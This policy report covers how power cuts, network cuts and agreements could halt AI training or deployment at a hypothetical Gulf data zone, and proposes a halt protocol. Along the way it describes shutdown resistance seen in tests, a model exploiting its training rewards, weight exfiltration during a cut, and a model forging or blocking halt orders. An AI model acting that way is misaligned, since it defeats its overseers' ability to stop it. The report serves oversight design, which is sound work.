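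A second Saudi project could depend less on the grid. The developer DataVolt plans a 1.5 GW "AI factory" at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, that would run entirely on renewable energy. Work has begun on 100 MW of the 360 MW first phase, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). If the finished campus had its own solar panels and batteries, cutting grid power might not stop it. But DataVolt is a Saudi company, so the Saudi government could order it to shut down.

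### How much training work a cut destroys

Developers rarely publish how often they save checkpoints, but the rate of hardware faults gives a rough idea. In 2024 Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the zone's 180,000 training chips would have a fault about every 17 minutes. A run using all of them would make little progress unless it saved a checkpoint every few minutes or its software could work around failed chips.

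If the developer saved a checkpoint every 10 minutes, an abrupt cut would destroy at most 30,000 chip-hours of work, worth about $90,000 at an H100 rental price of $3 an hour. If it saved only every three hours, the loss could reach $1.6 million, still less than 1% of a 16-day run. If the site had even five minutes of battery power, the software could probably save a final checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

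The value of computing time rises with the size of the campus. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), the first two buildings should provide the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, and the full 1 GW cluster should provide that of about two million by early 2028. At the same rental rate, ten minutes of work on the full cluster would be worth about $1 million.

Idle time in the training half of the zone costs about $13 million a day, much more than the lost work, so the developer would care far more about how soon it could restart than about how abruptly the run had ended.

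### What an abrupt cut does to the grid

The host has more reason than the developer to worry about an abrupt power cut. Power stations have to match demand from second to second, so when a large customer suddenly disconnects, they briefly produce too much and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, other equipment disconnects to protect itself, and the disturbance spreads.

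In Virginia in 2024, the grid frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it. NERC concluded that the event was not dangerous but that larger ones could be.

A larger drop in data-centre demand came on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, reported that a line in northern Virginia failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage enough to make a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, switch too. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%. Its operators ordered power stations to generate less and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, without serious harm to the grid.

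Gulf grids would have less room for error as their campuses grow. Average Saudi demand is roughly 50 GW. The hypothetical zone would use about 1% of that, but the 14 GW of data-centre capacity that the kingdom hopes to build would use more than a quarter. Hundt and colleagues report that UAE data centres used only about 2% of the country's electricity in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE–US campus alone, at full capacity, could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. PJM also had help that Gulf operators would lack, because it belongs to a much larger grid covering most of eastern North America, where all the power stations help absorb a shock.

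A Saudi grid operator would therefore want to reduce the zone's supply in stages. Cutting 25 MW every minute would take about 20 minutes and give power stations time to adjust. A grid battery could also absorb the surplus. The one at Bisha, in the south-west, can take in 500 MW for up to four hours if it is empty.

Cutting power in stages works only if the zone cooperates. If its controls treated the first step as a fault and moved everything to generators, the grid would lose all 500 MW at once and the chips would keep running. The grid operator would need to know the zone's UPS and breaker settings in advance. American regulators have started to demand this kind of information. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert asking grid planners to collect data centres' UPS settings and reconnection times. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, then ordered NERC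 to file the first binding standards for data centres by 31 December. PJM expects rules on staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027.

The regulators want data centres to stop leaving the grid unexpectedly. They are not trying to stop AI, but a host could use the same settings to plan a safe cut and restart. NERC warns that large loads can also destabilize a grid by returning all at once, so the zone would have to reconnect in steps even after both governments had approved a restart.

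### Texas's power to disconnect data centres

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted on 20 June 2025, provides for disconnecting large data centres in an emergency. Its emergency rules cover customers with a demand of 75 MW or more, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025). By October 2025, large customers had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to connect 205 GW of new demand, up from 56 GW a year earlier. Data centres accounted for 70% of the 205 GW.

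The main power to cut off data centres applies during "firm load shed", when electricity is so short that ERCOT has to disconnect customers who were promised a steady supply. Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large, non-critical customers must then accept cuts. Utilities must install the necessary equipment, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but only for sites that connect after 31 December 2025. ERCOT can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their load, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls the power to disconnect sites remotely a "kill switch".

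Texas regulators have since applied stricter terms to data centres next to existing power plants. White & Case describes an order for a site that the company Crusoe is connecting beside the Goodnight wind farm. The site must disconnect completely from the grid when ERCOT tells it to in a transmission emergency. The order follows a 30-minute rule, though ERCOT must give at least an hour's notice when practicable.

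Much of this would be useful to a host state in an AI emergency. ERCOT knows before the emergency that it has the authority, the equipment is already in place, and nobody has to enter the building. But ERCOT uses this authority in response to electricity shortages, so it has no reason to object if a data centre keeps computing on diesel. The order would not affect OpenAI's off-grid campus. A law meant to stop AI would also have to cover backup generators and on-site power plants.

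There is no known Saudi or Emirati law like Senate Bill 6. The Saudi Grid Code sets out the duties of National Grid SA's customers, and grid codes usually let the operator disconnect a customer to protect the grid. That authority might not apply if a model were attacking Jordanian hospitals, because the attack would not endanger the Saudi grid.

### What a network cut stops

A deployed model would stop serving outside users within seconds of the zone losing its last outside connection. Cutting them all may take longer, because a large site usually has several fibre routes and could also have a satellite dish. If the model were attacking Jordanian hospitals, it would lose control of the attack, but malicious software it had already planted could keep running.

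A training run inside one site could continue if the site's outside network connection were cut. The chips exchange their results over the site's internal network, and the training data is normally in local storage. At Fairwater, the internal network can link hundreds of thousands of chips. The run would stall if the model was learning by using websites or computers elsewhere. Otherwise it would continue until a fault occurred that neither the software nor the on-site staff could fix.

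Cutting the network would also lock out the developer's engineers in California, so a host that wants to stop training should first ask them to stop it. The host should cut the network only if they refuse or the model is using the connection to do harm.

Runs that span several sites are more fragile. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin with dedicated fibre so that large jobs can use both. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, describing "a network of sites supporting that one job". If the hypothetical zone were part of such a run, Saudi Arabia could interrupt training on chips in other countries by cutting the zone's power or network. The developer would then drop the zone and resume more slowly on its remaining chips. It would lose more work if the newest checkpoint were stored only in the zone.

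### Why the weights survive

Cutting power or network access does not erase stored weights. A chip's working memory loses its contents without electricity, but storage drives keep their data, often for years, so the run or deployment can restart whenever the power returns.

Weights are also easy to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The full checkpoint needed to resume training is several times larger, but the drives holding it would still fit in a suitcase. A 100-gigabit-per-second fibre link could send the 2 terabytes abroad in under three minutes, and a 100-megabit-per-second satellite link could do it in about 44 hours.

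Five minutes of battery power is therefore enough to copy a frontier model out of the zone if the fibre is still working. A host that feared this, perhaps because the model seemed to be copying itself, would have to cut the network before the power. In the hypothetical zone, even that would not keep the model inside, because the developer already keeps checkpoints at a second site.

### What an emergency shutdown would require

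*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four capacities governments would need to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

- Tracking a rogue system to the hardware it is running on, for example through its internet address.
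- Slowing its spread, for example with identity checks at cloud providers and online financial services.
- Last-resort shutdown measures for a system that has spread beyond data centres. The paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons and cyberweapons.
- Circuit breakers in systems such as stock markets and power grids, so that one failure doesn't set off others.

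Barnett and colleagues consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down a system confined to data centres, but think it may be impossible once the system has spread to personal computers. The Virginia events mostly support the first claim, though someone has to stop the generators as well as cut grid power.

The paper also grades the technology for controlling AI outside emergencies. It gives the top grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, to monitoring or restricting work at the level of a whole data centre. Controls built into the chips get the lowest grade, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

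No government is known to have built the four capacities for AI since then, though parts of them exist for other purposes. Stock exchanges have long had automatic trading halts. Texas utilities must be able to disconnect new data centres, and G42 is piloting a system that tracks the work on its clusters. Tracking looks like the weakest of the four, since Hugging Face could not trace the agents that attacked it back to a data centre.

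### The levers compared

The times in the table are estimates for a site like the hypothetical zone, measured from the decision to act. All six levers leave stored weights intact, and copies at other sites keep running.

| Lever | Time to take effect | Reversibility | What keeps running in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the grid breaker | Seconds without backup; a day or more with it | Within hours, in steps | Everything on batteries, generators or an on-site plant |
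| Reduce the grid supply in stages | About 20 minutes for 500 MW | Easy, in steps | Anything the site moves to its own power |
| Switch off the grid supply, generators and batteries | Minutes once a crew is on site | Hours, or longer if equipment is damaged | Nothing |
| Block diesel deliveries | One or two days; weeks if the site reduces its load | Immediate while fuel remains | Everything, until the tanks are empty |
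| Close the gas pipeline to an on-site plant | Minutes to hours | Hours | Anything on grid power, stored gas or another fuel |
| Cut every outside network link | Seconds after the last link goes down | Minutes if somebody switched the links off; days if cables need repair | Training within the site, and the deployed model without outside users |

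## What surveys of incidents and laws show about stopping AI

An engineer or a crew at the breakers can stop almost any model in a data centre. *The Law of Stop*, by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examines how often anyone actually stops an AI system that is doing harm and how many laws require it. One of its two studies covers about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and the other covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Neither includes a training run in a foreign data zone, so the studies show how institutions tend to behave but cannot predict what would happen in the hypothetical 500 MW zone.

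### How often somebody stopped the system

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a non-profit compiles mostly from news reports. It includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. Perez took the 1,480 entries in the May 2026 version and set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. Perez dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

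Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In the other 241:

- A private organization, usually the developer, withdrew or suspended the system in 76 incidents. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it produced racist posts.
- A government agency ordered the stop in 58. California suspended the company Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021.
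- A court ordered it in 41. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.
- A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.
- An automatic mechanism inside the system stopped it in 32.

The automatic mechanism, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the least common. Cloud and platform cut-offs, the nearest equivalent to Oracle or Amazon suspending a customer in the Gulf, ended fewer than 3% of the incidents.

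The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because many of the harms were over before anyone could react, and the study does not count withdrawing a system afterwards as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The study records no stop in that case, but it does record one in 2018, when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. The two decisions look much alike, so the exact figure depends partly on a distinction between stopping a system and withdrawing it afterwards that is hard to make.

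### What was missing when nobody did

The coders also judged whether someone could have stopped the system, and found that a stop was possible at least in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means and the authority but did not act. Perez classifies 506 of the other 632 as lacking the legal authority to order or carry out a stop, and 126 as lacking the technology.

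COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics documented its errors and racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's cameras could not tell a white lorry from a bright sky.

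The balance changes sharply with the type of harm and the system's autonomy:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
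| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is weak evidence that technology would be the main obstacle to stopping an AI agent in a data zone, because 23 of those 30 agentic systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. A car has to recognize a hazard and brake within a second or so, whereas a developer can already cancel a job in a data centre, and stopping it an hour late may still prevent most of the harm. The hypothetical zone therefore has more in common with the incidents where authority was missing. The exception is detection, where technology can still be the obstacle, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

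Somebody stopped 32% of the agentic systems, compared with 18% of the non-agentic ones. The difference is mildly encouraging, but it rests on only 120 agentic incidents and on the study's least reliable labels. Perez could not tell whether agentic systems were stopped more often because institutions are warier of them or because they are more dangerous.

### How reliable the coding is

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak support for a claim about what was missing.

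Perez settled the disagreements by personal review and by rules that Perez had deposited in a public registry before applying them to the whole set. When no other rule settled a case, the default was the answer less favourable to Perez's argument. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the share was 83%. The broad finding that stops are uncommon in this database therefore looks reliable. But both models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

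The finding that authority is missing more often than technology is much less certain. One coding rule automatically put deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms in the "authority" group, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases in that group. Without those cases, authority would still be missing about twice as often as technology (257 cases to 126). But platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance. If the 249 cases were counted as technical gaps for that reason, technical gaps would be the majority, at 375 of 632.

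*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement from language models on a similar task, with a kappa of 0.92 between its main model and a human coder on 100 incidents. The models mostly had to identify the kind of harm, who suffered it and which company was involved, which is easier than judging what could have stopped a system. This suggests that Perez's questions cause more of the difficulty than the use of language models does.

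### What the databases leave out

Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016, about six times as many as Perez started with, which shows how much a single database misses. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people underreport AI harms so much that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

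Successful stops are especially easy to miss, because journalists have little to report when nothing goes wrong. Training stops may be the least visible. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither at the time. If a developer near Riyadh paused a run for the same reason, incident databases probably wouldn't list it, so Perez's 80% doesn't measure how often developers interrupt training.

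Two other surveys measure what people do after an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in an earlier version of the database that Perez used. Only 48 had a tagged public response, even though an acknowledgement was enough to count. The number is low partly because the editors began tagging responses only in 2023. The researchers also found that incidents with an identifiable responsible company did not get better responses. If that holds in a data zone, naming the operator in an agreement will not by itself make the operator act.

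*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found much more activity. It classified the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three databases. In each database, between 77% and 81% of entries included a restriction, a legal or financial measure, or a denial. But a company can deny responsibility or face a lawsuit while its system keeps running, and the study does not check whether anyone carried out the announced measures. Its results are compatible with Perez's, because organizations often react to an incident without stopping the system.

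### The seven laws with binding stop requirements

Perez's second study covers instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, in the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models | Users must suspend a risky system; regulators can remove systems and models from the market |
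| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users and service providers | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | AI businesses | The science minister can order a business to end a breach of its safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (in force 2026) | Developers and providers | They must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; state agencies can require suspension |
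| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Service providers | They must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Service providers | They must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat; regulators can order it to stop |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | Providers and their licensees | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer that disables the labelling of AI-generated content |

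Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven of 28. The survey also leaves out older laws not written for AI, such as the export-control statute behind the June directive to Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what AI laws provide than of what governments can do.

None of the seven laws expressly covers stopping a training run. Korea's older act comes closest, because an agency can send a request to a developer, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the agency can do this only when harm to life or body is imminent, and alarming test results would rarely meet that standard.

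Company policies cover development, but each company interprets its own. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it specified safeguards. It paused the work that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model to isolated test environments, and continued development.

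None of the seven laws is addressed to the companies that control the servers, chips or electricity, so the owner of a building like Khazna's would have no duty under them to shut anything down. None of the forty instruments is a Gulf state's own law. Saudi Arabia could adopt Korea's trigger, but it would have to extend the duty to building owners and power suppliers itself.

Under most of these laws, the company's own judgement or a breach of the rules triggers a stop. Perez counts only two triggers based on danger as judged by someone other than the regulated company: Korea's emergency shutdown, and a temporary Vietnamese power over systems that were already running when the law took effect. That count seems slightly low, because the EU AI Act also lets a national regulator take action against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is dangerous.

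No law in the survey fully specifies how a stop should work when several parties are involved. The EU act specifies whom each company must inform, but not the order in which the companies should act or who checks that the system has stopped. China's 2026 measures require a provider that limits or stops a service to keep the relevant records, while the other six laws have no rule on what to preserve. None of the seven laws specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence.

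Aviation regulators have a much clearer procedure for halting and resuming flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, when it issued a list of corrections that each aircraft needed before flying again. There would be no equivalent list for a model halted in a data zone unless the two governments and the developer wrote one.

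### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop by what makes each difficult. An escalator is the simplest to stop, because anyone can see the danger and press the button, usually without making things worse. But in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. A chemical plant needs trained staff to shut it down in a set order, since an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a leak. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so drivers, signallers and controllers must coordinate. With agentic AI, several companies each control part of the system, and the system may work around a stop.

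A halt in a data zone could resemble any of these cases, depending on the emergency. A fire is closest to the escalator, because anyone can see it. Cutting off a 500 MW training site is more like shutting down a chemical plant, because the steps must be done in the right order. Halting a model deployed in several countries is like halting a railway, because closing one site sends its users to the others. If the model is attacking hospitals through rented machines, halting it involves all the difficulties of halting agentic AI.

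People who cut the power need to know what depends on it, as a 2013 accident in Quebec shows. Firefighters dealing with a burning locomotive switched off its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes of a parked oil train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A Saudi crew could likewise switch off a model without knowing that a hospital depended on it.

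Railways also have a common rule book, which a zone under two governments may lack. Under a British rule book of 1898, a driver who ran over a warning detonator had to treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. No known zone agreement has a similar rule for an AI emergency in which Washington and Riyadh lose contact. Perez excludes cross-border orders from the article, so the four kinds of stop do not settle which government should decide.

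Recent tests found that some frontier models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown, even when told to allow it. Results vary greatly between models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results may count as evidence against widespread resistance. Perez's incident study classed only two cases as resistance: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of a model trying to keep itself running. An engineer can revoke a model's credentials, or a crew can open the breakers, without the model's cooperation.

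## What a pre-agreed halt protocol would contain

Before a data zone opens, the guest state, the host state and the operator could settle most disputes over a halt by agreeing on how to stop and restart a model. No published zone agreement is known to contain such a clause. Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their treaty for backups of state records, and no published account of the Saudi draft law mentions halting AI. A protocol would have to draw on proposals about AI in general, a few exercises and a 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents.

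### Proposals for stopping or slowing AI

Perez proposes an interruption plan, written before a system goes into use, that binds every party whose cooperation is needed to stop it. There are at least six places to interrupt an AI agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and stopping one can leave the others working. For example, if the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has already received.

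Perez doubts that voluntary cooperation would be enough. After the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Under Perez's plan, a government agency could order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would include reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it, and state the conditions for a restart and who certifies that they have been met. The plan is more complete than either of the July 2026 bills, but it assumes that one government has authority over all the companies involved. In the hypothetical 500 MW zone, the developer is under US authority and the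 electricity supplier is under Saudi authority.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a US government project to develop AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project could pass each formal checkpoint only by making a positive case that it was safe to continue. Both measures would also be useful in a data zone, where an engineer on the night shift may see the danger hours before a minister does.

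In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes slowing AI development across the industry. He calls for "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with employee-like access to each frontier developer, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Perez describes the coordinated checkpoints as agreements not to pass a defined capability level until stated conditions are met.

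Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to giving evaluators permanent access. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company had begun working with them by November.

Amodei's plan leaves out emergency stops. The first essay specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the second calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These remarks concern the whole field, so they don't rule out stopping one dangerous run, and Amodei does want developers to hold a model back when something looks wrong. But the plan has no rule on who may order a developer to do so if it will not. That is a large omission, given Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions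 of dollars in damage.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same omission. It is voluntary and recommends controls and audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

### Crisis channels and exercises

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. During President Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither defines an incident.

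Bessent expected a meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November to advance the wider dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, the day before the meeting opened, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, an alert might reach an official with no instructions and no power to stop anything.

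No similar channel between Washington and Riyadh is known. The two governments talk often, which helps because officials use a crisis line better if they already know each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this argument about Washington and Beijing.

A well-designed channel can save hours. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who suggests copying it for AI. As of 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic.

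Few published exercises deal with an AI out of control. The closest is Robot Insurgency, a 2025 exercise by the American think tank RAND. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks and had to work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their choices depended heavily on the answer. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July 2026, when it stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour exercise about an attack on an AI system, which focused on sharing information after the breach. No published exercise is known to have rehearsed a halt in a data centre under two governments.

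### The 1986 nuclear convention

Governments have a tested procedure for warning each other about nuclear accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced nothing for almost three days. Other countries found out when fallout on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

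The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the probable cause and the protective measures it plans. Each state must also name a contact point available around the clock.

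The convention puts the duty to warn on the state whose own facilities are involved, or that has jurisdiction or control over the company involved. That rule would need to change for a data zone. In the hypothetical zone, the developer is under American jurisdiction and the building is on Saudi soil, so each government might wait for the other to send the warning. It would be simpler to make the developer warn both at once.

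The IAEA tests the system regularly. Its smallest exercises check that the contact points answer, and its largest simulate a severe accident over a day or more. In October 2021, one of these large exercises simulated an accident at Barakah, the UAE's nuclear plant, and more than 70 countries took part, so Gulf officials already have experience with this kind of drill.

The convention also leaves the state where an accident happened to decide whether to report it, which would be a weakness in an AI protocol. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source and no state ever reported an accident. An AI training run emits nothing that a neighbouring state could measure, so an AI protocol needs a source of warnings other than the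 developer. The convention doesn't let anyone order a reactor to shut down, so it is a precedent only for the warning part of a halt protocol.

### Triggers and evidence

For the hypothetical zone, the protocol could be an annex to both the bilateral agreement and the developer's agreement with the Saudi authority. The building's owner and the electricity supplier would sign it too. The time limits suggested here are starting points that drills would have to test.

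The threshold for warning the governments should be lower than the threshold for stopping the model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that force a pause. The developer could have to warn both governments if its staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, which is the time limit OpenAI now uses internally. An immediate halt would require one of the following:

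- A model is causing serious harm to people or essential services in any country, or will probably do so within hours.
- A model keeps running after an authorized person has tried to stop it.
- The weights are leaving the zone without the developer's permission.

These triggers apply to training runs as well as deployed models. Alarming test results alone would not meet them. For such results, the protocol could give the two governments and the developer 24 hours to consult before the guest state decides whether to suspend the run, because there is usually time to discuss a test and a mistaken halt would be expensive.

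The second trigger is the easiest to apply, because anyone with access to the cluster can see whether the jobs have ended. The first depends on logs that mostly belong to the developer, so the protocol should also accept warnings from embedded evaluators and victims. If Jordan sent hospital logs that pointed to the zone, the developer might have an hour to show that its model was not responsible. Perez suggests something similar for the EU, where the regulator would have to investigate credible evidence from a company using a high-risk system and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

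### Who may order a halt

The two governments and the developer would each appoint a duty officer, available day and night. Any of the three could order a halt, but restarting after a government-ordered halt would require both governments' approval. For the first 72 hours, an order to stop would prevail over an order to continue. This rule would temporarily resolve the worst possible conflict between Washington and Riyadh, giving them time to talk.

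The developer can promise by contract to obey these orders, so the protocol would not have to wait for Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act. A contract is weaker than a statute, since a manager who broke it would face a claim for damages rather than prison, but it would give the duty officer an agreement to invoke at any hour. Saudi officials would still need authority under Saudi law before they could instruct the electricity supplier.

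Every halt order should specify which activities must stop. Barnett and colleagues separate three capacities that governments may need: restricting training, restricting inference, and restricting the further training of a finished model. An order that covers only the deployed model might let the developer keep improving it in another data hall. The order should also name every site where the developer has a copy of the model.

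### Proving that an order is genuine

A criminal or a hostile state could easily cut off thousands of users with a forged halt order. Perez therefore wants the recipient to check who sent a command and whether that person has the power to give it. The agent must not be able to decide whether the command binds it, or to disable the mechanism that carries it out.

Each duty officer in the zone could hold a physical key that signs orders digitally. The recipient would check the signature, then call back on a number the parties exchanged in advance. If the signing system failed, two officers could confirm the order by voice with codes from sealed envelopes. None of this equipment should be on a network the model can reach, because a model that broke into the company's email could block a real order or send a false one.

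### The order of the steps

1. **Cut outside access.** The operator disconnects customers and the internet, but keeps one protected line open for the developer's engineers. This comes first because it limits the harm to outsiders and keeps the weights from leaving.
2. **Save a checkpoint.** Saving the training run and copying the logs usually takes minutes. The operator skips this step if it would prolong serious harm or if the model is interfering with the copying.
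3. **Stop the jobs.** Engineers end the training run, the processes serving the deployed model, and any agent programs on other servers. They also revoke the credentials those agents were using.
4. **Power down.** If jobs are still running, a crew switches off the grid supply, the generators and the batteries. The grid operator reduces the load in stages to avoid a shock.

The first step could also hurt people who depend on the model. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without AI. For the zone, the developer could keep a list of essential users and have a weaker, older model ready to serve them from another site, provided the emergency did not involve that model too.

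### If the guest state or the operator does not act

The protocol's most valuable clause would let Saudi Arabia carry out the first and fourth steps alone. It would take effect when a halt trigger applies and either nobody from Washington or the developer answers a warning within 20 minutes, or the model is still running 20 minutes after a valid halt order.

Advance consent from the United States would remove much of the legal risk described in the treaties on data embassies. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Saudi Arabia would not have to prove necessity, and the utility's engineer would not have to wonder whether cutting the power breached an agreement with the United States. The consent would cover only the network equipment and the switchgear,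 so Saudi officers could not search the server halls or copy anything.

The protocol needs a rule for express refusals, since the Luxembourg treaty doesn't settle what happens after one. If Washington objected in time, Saudi Arabia could still proceed with the halt when the model was already endangering lives. If the danger was only predicted, the dispute would go to senior officials of both governments for the next six hours. American negotiators would probably resist even this, but they might accept it more readily if the same clause obliged Saudi Arabia to keep the power on at all other times.

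Chips could eventually make the fallback simpler. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop automatically unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their permission to run. But the technology is not ready, and whoever renewed the permission could stop any customer's processors by withholding it.

### Preserving evidence and checking the stop

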